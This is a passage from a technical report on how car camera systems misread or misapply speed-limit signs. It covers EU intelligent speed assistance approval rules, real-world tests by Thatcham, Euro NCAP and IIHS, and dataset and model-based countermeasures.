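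Whether a sign applies to a vehicle depends on the road, the direction of travel, the lane, the type of vehicle, the time and whether the limit has already ended. If a system judged each of these six correctly 98 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all six right only 89 per cent of the time. Only some of the evidence for these judgements is in the camera's view.

| Situation | What would settle whether the sign applies | Can a camera see it? |
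|---|---|---|
| Limit on an exit ramp or parallel road | Which road the sign stands beside, and which road the car is on | Usually, at close range |
| Limit for a bus lane | The lane markings and any words or symbol on the sign | Usually |
| Speed sticker on a lorry | The sticker's movement with the lorry | Yes |
| Sign turned towards another road | The street layout, or a matching sign that still faces the right way | Sometimes |
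| Upside-down sign | The orientation of the digits or symbol | Yes, unless the design looks the same both ways up |
| Roadworks sign left behind | Whether the temporary limit is still in force | Only indirectly |
| Start sign with no end sign | Where the limit legally ends | Often not |
| School-zone limit | The hours on the sign, the time and the school calendar | Only the hours |

### Limits on exit ramps and parallel roads

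The toll-road company Transurban tested ten cars from nine manufacturers on Sydney's motorways in 2018. For its *NSW partially automated vehicle trials* (2018), professional drivers covered 7,110 kilometres while observers logged how the cars behaved and cameras filmed inside and outside. Cars on the motorway sometimes picked up speed limits from exit ramps, parallel roads and 40 km/h bus lanes in the middle of the motorway. Cars on ramps or parallel roads picked up motorway limits much less often.

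The rarer error could be more dangerous if the car controls its own speed. On a ramp with a 100-metre radius, a car's sideways acceleration is 2.8 metres per second squared at 60 km/h and 7.7 at 100 km/h. The higher figure is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road and too much for them on a wet one. A car that wrongly slows from 100 to 40 km/h on the motorway creates a different danger, because the traffic behind closes on it at 60 km/h.

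The Sydney cars read about 90 per cent of static signs correctly, but that figure doesn't measure whether the signs applied to the cars. Transurban counted a sign as read when the car identified it and showed the right number on the instrument panel. A car on the motorway that displayed a ramp's limit of 60 would therefore have counted as reading the sign correctly.

Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, found the same problem in other cities. Its report *Implications of Traffic Sign Recognition (TSR) Systems for Road Operators* (2018) combined interviews with manufacturers and tests of a range of modern cars on roads in Melbourne, Sydney and Auckland, and on a track in Victoria. Austroads' summary of the results, *Traffic signs need changes to support automated vehicles* (2018), lists signs on side roads and exit ramps near motorways among the key issues.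 In *Austroads Connected and Autonomous Vehicles Traffic Sign Recognition Trials*, Arup, the engineering firm that carried out the study, gives the example of cars that stayed on the main motorway but registered the speed limit of a nearby exit.

The direction a ramp sign faces does little to distinguish it from a motorway sign. If a ramp leaves the motorway at 10 degrees and its sign faces straight down the ramp, a distant motorway camera sees the sign at an angle of roughly 10 degrees and 98 per cent of its full width. If the sign were turned another 10 degrees away, the camera would still see 94 per cent. Transurban recommended looking for ways to keep such signs visible on the ramp but less visible from the motorway, and Arup advised road operators to consider the camera's field of view when they place signs at exits. Moving the sign further down the ramp or behind a barrier would probably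 reduce its visibility from the motorway more than turning it.

### How software assigns a sign to a road and lane

The software first has to work out where the sign stands. One picture gives its direction but not its distance, so the system compares pictures taken from different places. Suppose the camera points straight ahead and a sign appears u₁ pixels to one side of the image's centre. After the car has travelled a distance d, the sign appears u₂ pixels to the side. The sign's original distance ahead, Z, and its distance to the side, X, are:

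Z = d × u₂ ÷ (u₂ − u₁)

X = u₁ × Z ÷ f

Here f is again the focal length in pixels, 1,660 in the earlier example. If a sign moves from 100 to 166 pixels off-centre while the car travels 20 metres, it was about 50 metres ahead at the start and stands 3 metres to the side. A sign that moves from 398 to 664 pixels over the same distance also started 50 metres ahead, but it stands 12 metres to the side and could belong to a ramp.

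A sign's sideways distance from the line straight ahead of the car shows whether it belongs to the car's road only if that road is straight. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres, the road 100 metres ahead lies 10 metres to one side of that line. A sign at that point, 13 metres to the left of the line, could be 3 metres from the car's path if the road bends left, or beside another road if the car's road is straight. The system therefore needs the shape of the road, from either lane markings or a map. Zhao and colleagues describe how newer systems put lanes, road edges and map features on a shared plan seen from above, which removes much of the perspective distortion. The plan's accuracy depends on the camera's calibration and on the calculation that projects the image onto the ground.

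Next, the system has to establish which road the car is on. Map matching compares the car's satellite position with the roads in a digital map. Suppose a service road runs 15 metres from the motorway, the positioning error has a standard deviation of 5 metres, and the satellite fix falls between the two roads, 6 metres from the motorway and 9 from the service road. If the errors follow a bell curve, the fix favours the motorway by:

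e^((9² − 6²) ÷ (2 × 5²)) ≈ 2.5 to 1

If both roads were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the car is on the motorway is 71 per cent. Further fixes a second apart add less evidence than independent fixes would, because satellite errors tend to persist from one fix to the next. The car's route is stronger evidence, since a car that was certainly on the motorway 200 metres ago can't be on the service road unless it has passed an exit.

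At the exit, the route doesn't show whether the car is still on the motorway or has taken the ramp. A ramp that leaves at 4 degrees is only 3.5 metres from the motorway lane after 50 metres, which is less than the positioning error in this example. A camera can detect the change much sooner, when the car crosses the line between the motorway and the ramp. Tunnels and underpasses also make positioning harder because they block satellite signals. In such places, Transurban's cars sometimes showed a change of speed limit when there was no sign, presumably because the system had looked up the wrong road or position in its map.

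The last step is to link the sign to a lane. A sign on a gantry, a frame that spans the road, may apply only to the lane below it. If the software misjudges the car's heading by one degree, a sign 100 metres away appears to shift sideways by 1.7 metres, enough to move it from the middle of a 3.5-metre lane to the edge. At 30 metres the shift is only half a metre, so waiting makes the estimate more accurate but leaves less time to act. In Sydney, a sign between a bus lane and an ordinary lane is equally close to both, so even with accurate positions the software has to read the words or symbol on the sign.

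Zhao and colleagues describe cameras as the main source of information for this work, supported by lidar, maps and knowledge of the lanes. But the benchmarks they reviewed show little about how often a system picks the wrong road or lane.

### Speed signs on buses and lorries

Buses in Sydney carry a 40 km/h sign on the back window, with text explaining that the limit applies when the orange lights beside it are flashing. The lights typically flash when the bus stops. Transurban's cars often read the sign on buses driving along the motorway with the orange lights off, and treated 40 as the motorway's limit. In parts of Europe, lorries and coaches carry round stickers that show their own top speed and could cause the same mistake.

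A camera can detect that such a sign is moving. Suppose a car at 100 km/h is 30 metres behind a bus travelling at 90 km/h. The car gains on the bus at 10 km/h, a tenth of the speed at which it approaches a fixed sign. Software that assumes the sign is fixed and uses the formula above would place it 300 metres away. But the sign's size in the image gives an estimate of 30 metres, so a system that compares the two estimates can reject the sign.

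That test fails when the vehicle is parked, because a sticker on a stationary lorry approaches at the same rate as a roadside sign. The system could check whether the sticker is inside the lorry's outline, although a roadside sign between the camera and a parked lorry would look similar. A stopped bus in Sydney is harder still, because its sign is most likely to apply when the bus has stopped. The software then has to check the bus's flashing lights over several frames, because a single frame may be taken between flashes.

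### Turned and upside-down signs

If a lorry knocks a no-entry sign round by 90 degrees, the sign may face drivers on the main road who are allowed to go straight on. Other parts of the scene may show the mistake, such as a second no-entry sign across the street that still faces the right way, or other cars driving past without trouble. A map that records one-way streets could also show it.

When a round sign has turned part of the way, the ratio of its width to its height roughly measures the angle, but not whether the sign has turned left or right. The nearer edge looks slightly taller, which could show the direction, but on a sign 66 pixels tall, seen from 15 metres, the difference is only about two pixels.

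Small turns of a sign are even harder to measure. If a round sign is 20 pixels tall and the software measures its width as 19, it calculates that the sign is turned 18 degrees. A one-pixel error could produce the same result for a sign that faces the camera squarely. So where two roads separate gradually, the shape of a distant sign can't show which road it faces.

It is usually possible to tell that a sign is upside down. *A challenging case for traffic sign detection*, a post on the forum of the street-photo platform Mapillary, reports an upside-down sign that the platform's software misidentified, and suggests that cities might like to receive reports of such signs. This single example doesn't show how common the error is. Upside-down speed limits are simple to check for, because 60 becomes "09" and 90 becomes "06", neither of which is a normal limit. But a classifier without a "none of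 these" option will still assign the sign a type from its list. Inverting a no-entry sign does no harm, because it looks the same after half a turn.

### Limits that have ended or apply only at certain times

The software can look for cones, barriers and workers to judge whether a 40 sign was left behind after roadworks, but their absence is weak evidence at first. Suppose that one temporary sign in 20 is a leftover, and that the first 200 metres look empty in 30 per cent of live roadworks and 95 per cent of finished ones. By Bayes' rule, an empty stretch then raises the chance of a leftover sign from 5 to 14 per cent. If only 1 per cent of live roadworks still look empty after 2 kilometres, an empty road at that point raises the chance to 83 per cent, but the car needs three minutes to drive that far at 40 km/h.

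A digital map can keep an old speed limit after the crew has removed the signs. In Sydney, one of Transurban's cars showed a reduced limit and slowed down without driver input where long-term roadworks had ended and no reduced-limit signs remained. The observers inferred, but did not confirm, that outdated map data was the cause.

The opposite problem arises when a start sign has no end sign. Software normally keeps the last limit in memory until something replaces it, so if the car passes no further sign, 40 can remain on the dashboard long after the restriction has ended. Deleting the limit after a fixed distance doesn't solve this, because 2 kilometres would be far too late for a 300-metre school zone and too early for a restriction that runs for 5 kilometres. Even an end sign may not help, since the cars in Arup's study couldn't understand signs that relied on words, such as "End Zone"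 and "Speed Ahead".

Those cars also did not apply conditions printed on signs. In school zones with limited hours, they adopted the lower limit at any time of day. The camera can capture the printed hours and the car has a clock, so reading the hours correctly would remove much of this error. The software would still need the dates of school holidays. The cars also failed to read limits that applied only to certain vehicles, which should be easier to fix because a car's type never changes.

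Austroads reports that cars misread many advisory speed signs as legal limits. An advisory speed is a recommendation, for example for a sharp bend. In Australia, the sign shows a black number on yellow, without the red ring of a speed limit sign, so the two are visibly different.

Another sign in Sydney sets a limit of 100 km/h if the electronic sign nearby is blacked out, so a car that overlooks the electronic sign can misinterpret this one. Transurban's cars sometimes adopted the 100 although the electronic sign was working and showed a different speed. Reading the text would not have been enough to prevent this, because the cars read only about half of the electronic signs correctly and failed to detect most of the others. If an electronic sign works 95 per cent of the time and a car overlooks half of the working ones, an electronic limit is displayed in about 90 per cent of the cases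 where the car detects none.

### Rules on where signs should stand

Consistent placement helps software determine which signs to rely on. Austroads' *Recommended changes to physical infrastructure practices* recommends that road agencies make sign heights and distances from the road consistent. Austroads' *Minimum Requirements for Traffic Signs, Traffic Signals and Line Markings* (2023) also considers whether agencies should change their practices so that signs appear where a car's system is designed to detect them.

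The farther a sign stands from the side of the road, the less time the camera has to read it. In the earlier example, a sign 3 metres to the side of the camera's path left the picture about 5 metres ahead of the car. A sign 8 metres to the side would leave the picture at 14 metres. If the recogniser can read both from 50 metres, a car at 110 km/h has 1.5 seconds to read the nearer sign and 1.2 seconds to read the farther one.

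Strict rules about sign position can also make software miss valid signs. Software that rejects any sign below a certain height would discard some clutter, but also a temporary limit posted on a low roadside stand, which drivers have to obey.

Austroads' *Infrastructure Changes to Support Automated Vehicles on Rural and Metropolitan Highways* (2019) audited 8,000 signs along 25,000 kilometres of main roads in Australia and New Zealand. According to the Australian research organisation NTRO (2019), the audit found that software could reliably detect and read speed-limit signs in real time, provided they were in the correct position. This finding is not evidence that software can also read misplaced signs.

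### How much the recorded cases reveal

The Sydney trials show that cars on sale in 2018 adopted limits from ramps, bus lanes and passing buses, but not how often they did so per sign or per kilometre. Transurban published no count of these errors and described its figures as indicative only and not statistically significant. The total distance of 7,110 kilometres also makes the trials look larger than they were, because the Sydney network is a 113-kilometre loop. The cars drove the equivalent of about 63 laps, or roughly six each, past many of the same signs.

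The observers would have missed some errors. Transurban left out cases where a sign showed the same speed as the instrument panel, because nobody could tell whether the car had read the sign. If a car on an 80 km/h motorway reads an 80 sign meant for an exit ramp, its display is still correct, but the same mistake at an exit marked 60 would make it show the wrong limit.

Cars were also improving. Transurban had run similar trials in Melbourne in 2017, and by 2018 it found that some cars could tell exit-ramp signs from motorway signs. But mistakes also mattered more, because some of the newer cars slowed down by themselves when the limit changed.

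In many cases, Transurban's observers couldn't tell from the instrument panel whether a speed limit came from the camera or the map. Anyone investigating a crash would face the same difficulty, because a dashboard photograph of a 40 limit doesn't show whether it came from a bus, a ramp or an old map entry. The Austroads study avoided this problem on its test track by isolating the raw output of the sign-recognition system from the other data. To trace an error on a public road, an investigator would need a similar record from the car, showing each limit and its source.

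## Road tests of cars on sale and the approval rule behind them

The Sydney trials found cars showing the wrong speed limit but didn't measure how often it happened. Later tests do, partly because the European Union now approves a new car only if it shows the right limit for most of a long test drive. That requirement leaves out most hidden, turned and misplaced signs. Its measure of accuracy also lets a car pass despite getting many changes of speed limit wrong.

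### What a car has to do for approval

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), amended in 2023, sets the technical rules for intelligent speed assistance (ISA). EU law has required ISA in new types of vehicle since July 2022 and in all new vehicles since July 2024.

Two short tests check how the car responds to single signs. In one, testers choose at least three signs that show a number, including an electronic one, and drive past them. The car has to display each limit within two seconds of passing the sign, which is 28 metres at 50 km/h and 72 metres at 130 km/h. The car's map must not contain these signs, so the car can't look up the limits. The other test uses signs that set a limit without showing a number, such as those at the start of a motorway, and the car may use its map.

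The car also has to complete a 400-kilometre drive on public roads. Towns, country roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15 per cent of the driving must be in darkness. The displayed limit has to be right for at least 90 per cent of the total distance and at least 80 per cent of the distance on each type of road. This share is the car's distance-based accuracy:

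distance-based accuracy = distance driven with the right limit displayed ÷ total distance driven

Suppose 100 of the 400 kilometres are in towns. The car may show the wrong limit for 40 kilometres overall, and up to 20 of those can be in towns. If the limit in towns changes once a kilometre, a car that stays wrong until the next change can misread 20 of the 100 changes and still pass. If it corrects each mistake halfway to the next change, it can misread 40.

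The carmaker, the testers and the approval authority agree on the route in advance, and under the rules they should avoid extreme choices. Testers may accept the carmaker's own data for part of the drive, and they may stop after 300 kilometres if the result has settled. The carmaker has to maintain the required accuracy for 14 years after building the car. If the system relies on a map, the carmaker has to offer updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years.

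Some limits depend on the weather, the time of day or whether the car is towing a trailer. The rules allow a car that can't take such a condition into account to assume the most common one. So a car that still shows 130 km/h on a French motorway in the rain, when the limit drops from 130 to 110, can count as right. The rules also treat a sign as "applicable" if it governs at least one lane of the car's carriageway, so they don't clearly require a car to tell one lane's limit from another's.

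### Signs outside the requirement

A car has to meet these standards only where the signs are in good order and clearly visible. Each sign's design, size and position must follow national standards. The sign must have no damage that materially affects its appearance, and nothing may cover any part of it. The view of the sign must be clear for at least one continuous second, without blinding sun, fog, heavy rain or snow.

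Most of the problems in the earlier sections therefore fall outside the requirement, although some do not.

| Situation | Does the requirement apply? |
|---|---|
| A branch covers part of the sign | No |
| A van leaves a clear view for only 0.7 seconds | No |
| The sign has turned 60 degrees on its post | No, because its position breaks the standard |
| A lorry has folded the plate | No, if the fold materially changes the sign's appearance |
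| A correctly mounted sign appears at a slant on a bend | Yes |
| A car on the motorway shows the limit from an exit ramp | Yes, if the motorway's own signs are in order |
| A sound 40 sign remains after roadworks | Unclear |

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2020), a draft that circulated with comments from a road-safety group, excluded turned and leaning signs more explicitly. It listed rotation and tilt among the aspects of a sign's position that had to meet the national standard. The final text keeps this condition but does not mention rotation or tilt.

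The Commission also changed the required viewing time while writing the rules, from half a second in an early draft to one second. The sign behind the van was visible for 0.7 seconds, so it would have counted under the early draft but doesn't under the final rules.

The rules don't say how close the car must be during that second. In the earlier example, a sign 0.6 metres wide would be about 7 pixels wide at 150 metres. If a lorry then hid it for the rest of the approach, the car would have had its full second of clear view but could never have read the number. The requirement can therefore include a few signs that the camera cannot read, and it leaves out many that a good recogniser could read.

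### Why the Commission set these limits

The European Commission gives its reasons in the preamble to the regulation. It acknowledges that missing, vandalised or damaged signs, "erroneous sign placement", bad weather and complicated restrictions can give a car ambiguous information. It concludes that the driver is always responsible for obeying the law, and that ISA is a "best-effort" system meant to alert the driver where possible. It adds that the rules should not require the system to interpret speed limits better than an average driver, since these cars don't have to drive themselves.

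There are good practical reasons for this approach. Carmakers can't control roadside hedges, and nobody can read a number completely covered by leaves. Two cars tested a month apart might also pass different overgrown signs, which would make their results hard to compare.

But the list of exclusions means that a car does not have to read some signs that an average driver would understand easily. Most people can read a 30 sign with a dented edge or a few leaves across the red ring, and can see that they have entered a village even when its speed-limit sign has turned away.

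The preamble also says that a real sign showing a number should take precedence over any other information in the car. This helps at new roadworks, where the map may still hold the old limit. But when a crew has left a sign behind, the car shows the obsolete limit even if its map is right. If one temporary sign in 20 is a leftover, as assumed earlier, following the sign is right 19 times out of 20.

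The camera's report of a sign can be wrong, however. If the software always puts the camera first, a misread sign will replace a correct limit from the map, just as a correctly read sign would replace an outdated one. The Commission says systems that combine a camera, satellite positioning and up-to-date maps are the most reliable, but the preamble doesn't explain how certain a camera reading must be before it overrides the map.

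The preamble encourages national governments to place numbered signs correctly, mark the start and end of every speed zone, and put signs at junctions where the limit is hard for both drivers and cars to determine. These measures are voluntary, so a carmaker has to pass the test whether or not governments improve their signs.

### The objection, and the measure that disappeared

The European Transport Safety Council, a group that campaigns for safer roads, objected to the exclusions before the Commission adopted the rules. It argued that only signs in good condition would automatically count towards a car's score, so accuracy could be significantly lower on real roads than in the approval test, depending on the state of the signs.

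The size of that effect depends on how many signs are impaired and how badly cars read them. Suppose 7 per cent are impaired, roughly the share in Utah's vehicle survey, and a car reads 95 per cent of sound signs but only 64 per cent of impaired ones, like the network tested on covered signs in Bishkek and Tashkent. Its overall accuracy would be 93 per cent. So the objection is right about the direction of the effect, but excluding impaired signs would raise this car's score by only 2 percentage points on average. The difference would be much greater on a street where hedges cover half the signs.

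ETSC's proposed remedy was a higher pass mark. In its *Response to the draft delegated act on Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA)* (2020), it asked for cars to read correctly 99 per cent of signs that show a number and 95 per cent of signs that set a limit without one, with distance-based accuracy of at least 95 per cent. This standard would remove many errors at clean signs, but it wouldn't show how well a car reads covered or turned ones.

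The demand for 99 per cent of signs referred to event-based accuracy, the share of signs passed at which a car gets the speed limit right. The draft rules required 90 per cent and allowed no more than two false readings per 100 kilometres. The final rules dropped both requirements and kept only the distance-based measure.

The explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 23.6.2021* (2021) doesn't say why, but it records concerns that the required accuracy would be hard to reach, particularly for signs without numbers. Mapmakers told ETSC that these signs set about 60 per cent of Europe's speed limits.

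### The review due by the end of 2025

The rules let carmakers choose among four ways for the car to respond when the driver exceeds the limit. The accelerator pedal can push back against the driver's foot, the car can reduce its own power, or a light can flash, followed after a few seconds by either a sound or a vibration in the pedal. According to the memorandum, there was no conclusive evidence in 2021 about which of the four would work best on real roads. The Commission committed to assessing them by 31 December 2025.

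It is unclear whether the Commission met that deadline. In June 2026, ETSC (2026) welcomed a commitment to evaluate the General Safety Regulation, the parent law, in 2027.

Even if the review had been on time, it would have revealed little about how well the systems read signs. For the review, carmakers had to report how much of the time drivers kept the system on, how long they waited before turning it off and how often they overrode the displayed limit. None of these figures shows whether the displayed limit was correct. A driver who overrides a displayed 40 may be speeding, or may have noticed that the true limit is 80.

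How a car responds to a speed limit affects how much harm a wrong limit can do. A flashing light leaves the driver in control of the speed, but the rules allow a car that limits its own speed to slow at up to 3 metres per second squared. If such a car read a 60 km/h ramp sign while travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway, it could slow to 60 in less than five seconds unless the driver pressed harder on the accelerator.

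### Three cars on British roads

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, tested cars on real roads in 2026 and measured distance-based and event-based accuracy. According to Auto Express's *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, its staff drove an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5 a little over 4,500 miles in total over more than three weeks. Each time the speed limit changed, they recorded whether the car displayed the new limit.

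| Car | Right for this share of distance | Right at this share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Almost 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

All three cars exceeded the EU's overall threshold of 90 per cent of distance, though the published figures don't show whether they reached 80 per cent on each type of road. Only the BMW would have met the event-based threshold in the Commission's draft. That comparison may slightly understate the cars' performance, because the draft excluded signs in poor condition, which Thatcham's figures may include.

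All three also displayed limits that don't exist in British law. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports several instances of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Some of the low numbers may have been errors of applicability, in which the camera correctly read a sign at the entrance to a car park or other private land but applied it to the wrong road. A limit of 100 mph is harder to explain that way.

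Counting errors doesn't show how serious they were. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that the Tesla was usually wrong by 10 mph and the BMW by much more. If the Tesla's errors averaged 10 mph and the BMW's averaged more than 18 mph, the BMW would have the larger average error per speed-limit change, even though it made mistakes much less often.

The press reports don't give the number of speed limit changes in the test. If each car drove a third of the distance and the limit changed every two miles, each event-based score would be based on about 750 changes, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The differences between the cars would then be too large to explain by chance. Thatcham told Autocar (*Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*) that the three systems represent 10 per cent of those in new cars,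 so the results may not be typical of the rest.

The reports also say that Britain, like the EU, requires ISA in new cars. But in RAC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*, a spokesperson said in 2024 that British law did not require it, though carmakers were unlikely to leave it out.

### Why the two measures differ

A long stretch of motorway carries more weight in the distance-based measure than in the event-based one, which counts it only once. Suppose a 60-kilometre trip has 50 kilometres of motorway with a single limit, then ten one-kilometre town streets, each with a new limit. A car that gets three of the town streets wrong is right for 57 of the 60 kilometres, or 95 per cent, but at only eight of the 11 changes, or 73 per cent.

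Event-based accuracy is not always the stricter measure. If the car gets every town street right but misreads the motorway limit and never corrects it, it is right at 91 per cent of changes but for only 17 per cent of the distance. The EU also sets a separate threshold for each road type, which exposes some of the errors that are not apparent in the overall figure. The car that got three town streets wrong would fail because it was right for only 70 per cent of the distance in town.

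Thatcham's figures give a rough idea of how long the errors lasted. If every error begins at a misread change, then:

share of distance wrong = share of changes wrong × (average length of a wrong stretch ÷ average length of all stretches)

The MG showed the wrong speed limit for 8.7 per cent of the distance and at 25.7 per cent of the changes. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.34, so its average error lasted about a third of the average distance between changes. If the limit changed about every 3 kilometres, the average error would have lasted about a kilometre. The same calculation gives about a ninth for the Tesla and a sixth for the BMW.

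Several things could explain such short errors. The cars may have made most of their mistakes in towns and at roadworks, where limits change often. They may have corrected themselves when they reached a repeat of the sign or a section with better map data. Some may have updated the limit late. Autocar reports that Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds, so a car that took four seconds to update may have counted as wrong at that change, although at 30 mph it would have driven only about 50 metres with the wrong limit.

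These explanations have different consequences for safety. A car that shows the new limit two seconds late is a minor nuisance, but one that shows 60 all the way through a short 30 zone gives the driver the wrong limit where the lower one matters. It is impossible to tell from the two percentages which explanation applies.

Some errors probably didn't begin where the speed limit changed. A car that reads a 40 off the back of a bus on a road with a constant limit adds to the distance driven with a wrong reading, but it hasn't misread a change. If Thatcham's test included such errors, the stretches after misread changes were even shorter than the calculation suggests.

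### Longer drives and a closed track

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their safety stars, has also started to measure both kinds of accuracy. Until 2025, it tested cars on a single 100-kilometre route. Autocar notes that under the older tests, Euro NCAP had described the speed assistance in the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, which includes the i5, as "adequate".

The drives are now much longer. Under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), testers drive each car at least 2,000 kilometres through three to five countries, with at least a tenth of the distance at night. According to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*, testers compare the speed limit the car displays with the true limit, which lidar, radar and cameras on the car help establish.

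The protocol counts an event whenever the true limit changes and whenever the display changes. The display has to change within two seconds before or after the true limit does. Counting display changes catches errors that a count of real changes would miss. If the display in a car on the motorway wrongly switches to a ramp's limit of 60 and then back to 110, both switches appear to count as errors, even if the mistake lasts only a few hundred metres.

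The distance-based measure is easier to pass. At least 60 per cent of the driving in each country is on motorways and similar roads, and 5 to 10 per cent is in towns. A car that was wrong on every metre of town road but right everywhere else would still be right for at least 90 per cent of the distance, above the protocol's threshold of 80 per cent. The protocol has no separate threshold for towns, so testers have to rely on the event-based measure to detect such a car.

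The threshold for events is less clear. A Euro NCAP draft (2024) set it at 80 per cent, but the July 2026 version gives it as "80 -10%", which may mean that 70 per cent is enough. If they repeated their results from Thatcham's test, the BMW and the Tesla would pass at either threshold, but the MG would pass only at 70 per cent. A car that fails keeps its approval. Each measure is worth two of the 40 points for vehicle assistance.

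The planned American test is much simpler. Under the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), a car drives along a straight, flat, closed track in daylight and good weather. It passes two speed-limit signs at least 152 metres apart, the second with a lower limit, and testers check whether it displays the limits. In further runs, they check whether the car warns a driver who exceeds a limit of 25 or 45 mph. The institute will decide how to rate cars after a first round of testing.

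The signs on the track are easy to read. Each is at least 61 centimetres wide and stands about 3.7 metres from the edge of the lane. A camera in the middle of an ordinary lane, 50 metres away, sees the sign at an angle of about 6 degrees and at 99 per cent of its full width. The institute chose a closed track so that its drivers wouldn't have to break the speed limit on public roads, which makes sense for testing warnings. A good result will show that a car can read a clean sign and respond to it, but not how often it gets the limit right in traffic.

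| Test | Where | Distance per car | What it measures | Hidden, turned or damaged signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU approval drive | Public roads in the EU | 400 km | Distance | Outside the requirement |
| Thatcham Research | Public roads in Britain | About 2,400 km, if divided equally | Distance and changes | Not stated in press reports |
| Euro NCAP | Public roads in three to five countries | At least 2,000 km | Distance and changes | No exemption in the accuracy rules |
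| IIHS draft | Closed track | A few short runs | Display and warnings | None on the track |

Euro NCAP's drives may come closest to ordinary use, because its accuracy rules have no exemption for signs in poor condition. But a lorry that hides a sign from the car's camera may also hide it from the cameras meant to establish the true limit. The protocol assumes "perfect ground truth", which testers can achieve only if they also know the limit from another source, such as a separate drive along the same road.

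### Causes that the scores combine

Suppose a car enters a village with a 30 limit and continues to show 60 for 400 metres. A hedge may have covered the sign, the sign may have turned on its post, or a road crew may have put it up in the wrong place. The camera may have read the sign correctly, but the software used an old map entry instead. If the sign was electronic, the camera may have caught it with some of its lights off, because many such signs flicker faster than people can see. Each cause produces one wrong event and 400 metres of wrong distance.

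None of the four tests separates these causes in its scores. Thatcham's results contain only two clues, both about the Tesla. Al-Ani told Auto Express that the car struggled in the countryside, where its map data was weaker, and that electronic signs caused it problems. He didn't say how many of its errors each problem caused.

Comparing the cars shows that many of the errors were avoidable. The BMW was wrong at 9.7 per cent of the changes and the MG at 25.7 per cent. If all three cars drove the same roads, then for at least 16 per cent of the changes the MG must have been wrong and the BMW right. Equipment already on sale could determine the limit at those places, so the state of the signs didn't make the MG's errors inevitable. The BMW may have had a better camera, software or map, and it could have used the map where a sign was hidden from both cameras.

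A closed track would be a good place to measure the effect of cover and angle. Testers could drive the same car past the same sign with the sign turned to zero, 30 and then 60 degrees, and repeat the runs with a branch over part of the number. The car's map would need to have no speed limit for the track, as in the EU's short test, so that the limit could come only from the camera. The draft American protocol includes no such runs.

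On public roads, testers would need a picture of the sign each time the car got the speed limit wrong, and the car's own record of where that limit came from. Euro NCAP already records its drives with several sensors and logs how the car reacts, so it may have some of the pictures, but its protocol requires only the two overall scores.

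## Countermeasures and how far they have been shown to work

Better equipment and training can prevent some of the errors found in road tests. But when leaves hide the important part of the number on a speed limit sign, the car needs another view of the sign or a map, or a crew has to cut back the leaves. If none of these is possible, the safest thing the software can do is show no limit.

### Larger datasets and pretrained models

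Training a network on signs from many countries, cameras and kinds of weather should reduce the number of unfamiliar pictures it receives on the road. Zhao and colleagues' TS-1M dataset combines public collections, including the German, Chinese and Mapillary datasets, with other pictures from the internet, and sorts them into 454 sign types. It contains about 975,000 original pictures and 293,000 altered copies. The team made the copies by rotating, flipping, shifting or resizing signs, changing their brightness or colour, or adding blur and noise. It limited the changes so that arrows and numbers kept their meaning. None of the alterations covers part of a sign, and the pooled datasets already overrepresented visible signs.

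The team trained 19 models on TS-1M. All had already been trained on other images, some on labelled photographs, some on unlabelled ones and some on images paired with text. One test used only signs smaller than 30 by 30 pixels.

| Model | Earlier training | All test signs | Small signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Images with text | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| ConvNeXt | Labelled photographs | 94.3% | 90.9% |
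| MoCoV3 | Unlabelled photographs | 93.9% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs | 92.6% | 87.7% |
| MAE | Unlabelled photographs | 91.6% | 83.3% |

CLIP lost 2 percentage points on small signs, while MAE lost 8. Zhao and colleagues call this test "low-clarity", but they chose the pictures by size alone, so it shows how well the models read distant signs rather than covered ones.

The scores may also be somewhat too high, because pictures of the same physical sign could appear in both the training and test sets. The team only made sure that each picture stayed in the same set as its altered copies. In a stricter test, they trained the models without one entire dataset or any other pictures from the same region, then tested them on that dataset. Over ten such tests, CLIP averaged 93.5 per cent and ResNet-50 averaged 89.0. On Polish signs, CLIP scored 97.2 per cent and ResNet-50 scored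 84.6. This is good evidence that broad pretraining helps with unfamiliar signs, although CLIP differs from the other models in design as well as in training. Before it trained on TS-1M, CLIP named only 7 per cent of the signs correctly, so pretraining wasn't enough by itself.

Zhao and colleagues also drove a car with cameras and lidar along 1.4 kilometres of university roads. CLIP identified the signs, a larger vision-language model called LLaVA wrote out the rule for each, and the software placed 34 signs on a three-dimensional map. They present the drive as an illustration of map-making, not a test of accuracy.

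LLaVA would be hard to run in a car, since it processed only eight pictures a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, compared with 294 for CLIP. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested nine models small enough for a car's computer. The sign test used 250 pictures from a driving simulator, with signs 10 to 50 metres away on otherwise empty roads and five possible answers. The best model scored 86 per cent and the worst 52. Twenty-three volunteers averaged 83 per cent, too close to the best model to show a real difference. The Qwen models' accuracy barely fell between 10 and 30 metres.

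These results are encouraging for clean signs, but the same models had serious weaknesses elsewhere. On real photographs, none did much better than chance at telling whether a person was walking left or right, even at 5 metres. Theodoridis and colleagues didn't test arrow signs, but a model that confuses left and right could misread them. Slightly rewording the sign question, to "What traffic sign is visible in the image?", also changed one model's accuracy by 24 percentage points.

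Neither study measures the benefit of larger datasets for hidden signs. Adding pictures of real covered signs to the training data addresses the problem more directly and probably helps, but the Bishkek and Tashkent experiment left the size of the benefit unclear.

### Models that work from the visible parts

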